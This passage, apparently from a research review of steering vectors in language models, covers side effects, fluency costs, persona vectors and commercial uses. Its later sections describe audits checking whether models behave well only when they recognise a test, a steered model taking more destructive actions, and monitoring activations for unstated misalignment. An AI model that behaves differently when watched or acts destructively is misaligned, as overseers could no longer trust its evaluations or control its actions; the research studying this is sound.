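| Less hallucination | Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Less hallucination | Llama | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
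| Less hallucination | Qwen | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

A negative ratio means that the target moved the wrong way, because E can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead describe negative ratios as cases where entanglement grew more than the target improved. A ratio can also be high when the effect is small. LAT had ratios of 7.05 and 8.70 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, although no method had a large effect on bias.

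DIM and CAA both start from a difference of means, yet their ratios for harmful compliance in Llama are 6.50 and 0.87. The different prompts used to find the direction may explain some of this gap, but the two methods also intervene differently. Specificity therefore depends on the whole procedure, including the layer, the strength and whether the method adds or removes the direction, not only on the vector.

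Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, were among the most affected, along with moral and political judgement. In the worst case, performance on a social behaviour fell by 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for lost capabilities would have missed most of the side effects. The side effects also depended on the model. For example, steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

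To limit side effects, the standard setup rejected directions that changed next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, another option, intervenes only when the activations indicate a relevant prompt. For harmful compliance, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with much less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold. Conditional steering limits when the vector is active but doesn't make its direction more specific to the concept. In Llama, conditional steering against one type of hallucination still made the model more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

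Entanglement can occur even when a vector contains only one concept. For example, a perfectly isolated compliance vector may make a model both answer harmful requests and agree with users' mistakes, because both behaviours depend on compliance. Other causes are a confound in the extraction data and interference from overlapping directions. To test for a confound, researchers could recompute the vector from pairs that hold sycophancy constant and see whether the side effect disappears. If interference is the cause, the side effect should grow sharply with steering strength.

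### The cost in fluency

Steering can also make text less fluent. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. One task was to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, in answers to generic prompts like "Tell a story". The other was to avoid toxic continuations. A larger language model rated concept presence, toxicity and fluency, and its ratings agreed substantially with those of human raters.

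In the pretrained models, steering that added a concept usually made the text much less fluent. One model steered towards carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". CAA balanced effect and fluency best among the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning were better on both.

In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely added the concept, and the text stayed almost as fluent as before. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. However, the small loss of fluency suggests that the vectors hardly disturbed these models, so stronger steering might have added more of the concept while making the text less fluent. Testing a range of strengths would show whether instruction-tuned models lose more fluency than other models for the same increase in the concept.

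For toxicity, the order was reversed, and all the steering methods removed it more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning did. Steering also reduced toxicity substantially after pretraining on 4chan data. Removing a concept may be easier than adding one because many harmless continuations are acceptable, while adding carrots to a story requires the model to write coherently about them. But toxicity was the only concept the researchers tried to remove, so the difference could be specific to toxicity.

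The study also casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of side effects. Researchers often use a second language model to compute the perplexity of steered text, assuming that fluent text is predictable. Across the experiments, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency. After its first repetition, the carrot sentence is far more predictable than an original metaphor. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81. This criticism doesn't apply to experiments that measure how well a steered model predicts ordinary human text, because repetition can't improve that score.

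### Persona vectors

Much of the 2026 work on steering concerns persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a model contrasting system prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, collect its answers to the same questions, and filter the answers with a language model. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that don't. Filtering ensures that the trait appears in the text, but the trait still varies with the instruction to display it.

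Traits that occur together in ordinary writing also have overlapping vectors. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a positive cosine similarity between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", and suggests this is because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive. Its experiments indicate that the side effects of such overlaps are predictable, so a developer could compensate for them. However, the vector itself would still affect other traits, and predicting these effects requires a vector for every other trait that matters.

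*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a 2026 audit of open-weight models, found that steering two traits at once could make them interfere destructively, but only when both were traits the model had to be steered towards. Traits the model showed by default stayed stable. The audit also found that when the standard procedure produced no usable vector for a trait, a vector from a related fine-tuned model could sometimes steer it. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that a model has no direction for the trait.

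*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B in strategic games and found that raising and lowering a trait had consistently unequal effects. If steering were linear, adding −v would have exactly the opposite effect to adding v. The paper suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on one axis. Another possible reason is that the model is already close to the maximum for a trait, as *PERSONA* found for traits that training encourages, such as dependability. In the games, the model's rhetoric also didn't always match the strategy it played, so a test that scored only the wording could have missed steering's effect on its choices.

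Steering can change refusal as a side effect, which directly affects safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared two uses of persona vectors. Ordinary steering applies the vector while the model answers. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to reduce how much training builds the trait into the model's weights. Without either method, fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%.

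Preventative steering kept the text coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Ordinary steering, applied to the original models, reduced traits to below 6%. Coherence usually stayed above 89%, but fell to 40% when the researchers steered Llama strongly against hallucination. The two methods started from very different levels of the trait, so these figures don't show which is better. The vectors also appeared to be partly entangled with refusal, which mostly made the models safer, except with the sycophancy vector in Llama. Each result comes from a single run.

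Persona vectors thus have the same limit on strength as other steering vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also treats steering strength as a trade-off between expressing the trait and keeping the text coherent.

### Steering in commercial models

AI companies use steering to investigate their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measure the effects in longer audits and in honeypot scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview takes the same approach. These experiments check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. If it behaves worse when that recognition is suppressed, the original test result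 was too optimistic.

This inference depends on the vector changing only its intended concept. A direction computed from obvious tests and ordinary conversations might also contain suspicion or general caution. Suppressing caution could make a model behave worse even if it never treats tests differently. Steering with random vectors of the same length would control for the general disturbance that steering causes, and steering with vectors for caution alone would control for the effect of caution.

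A steering vector can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that steering with positive emotion vectors made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) traced a specific failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a single internal feature. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Steering against one refusal feature restored it to 93%. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers, but it does not show that the feature affects only this behaviour. A feature involved in refusal could easily influence other responses to dangerous requests.

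Developers have also considered using steering vectors in products. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. The possible methods included steering vectors (quoted in Willison, 2026). Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, after strong criticism, Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards within 48 hours and replaced them with a visible switch to another model. Hidden steering would have made side effects particularly hard to notice, because users couldn't have known whether steering had caused a poor answer.

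### Predicting a concept and changing it

The null space also helps explain why a direction can predict a concept without changing it. Suppose a model stores the truth of a statement in both the first and second coordinates of its activations, but later layers use only the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts truth perfectly, but steering along (1, 0) does nothing because that direction lies in the null space for every prompt. Steering along the difference of means, which is proportional to (1, 1), does change the model's answers because it changes the second coordinate. Removing the first coordinate from this vector would not change its effect on the output.

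The difference of means for truth and formality was the opposite case: it steered well but was a mediocre detector. Detection depends on how activations vary across texts, while steering depends on how later layers respond to a change in activations, so how well a vector does one doesn't determine how well it does the other.

Recent results on individual neurons show the same mismatch. Each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the activation when it fires, so the neuron can serve as a detector and its vector as a steering vector, without any labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled data, but steered about as well as methods trained on such data.

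Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes monitoring activations for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A direction can be useful for monitoring even if later layers don't use it, as long as it keeps tracking the concept in new situations. Steering vectors have to be tested on the model's behaviour, including behaviour the developer didn't intend to change.
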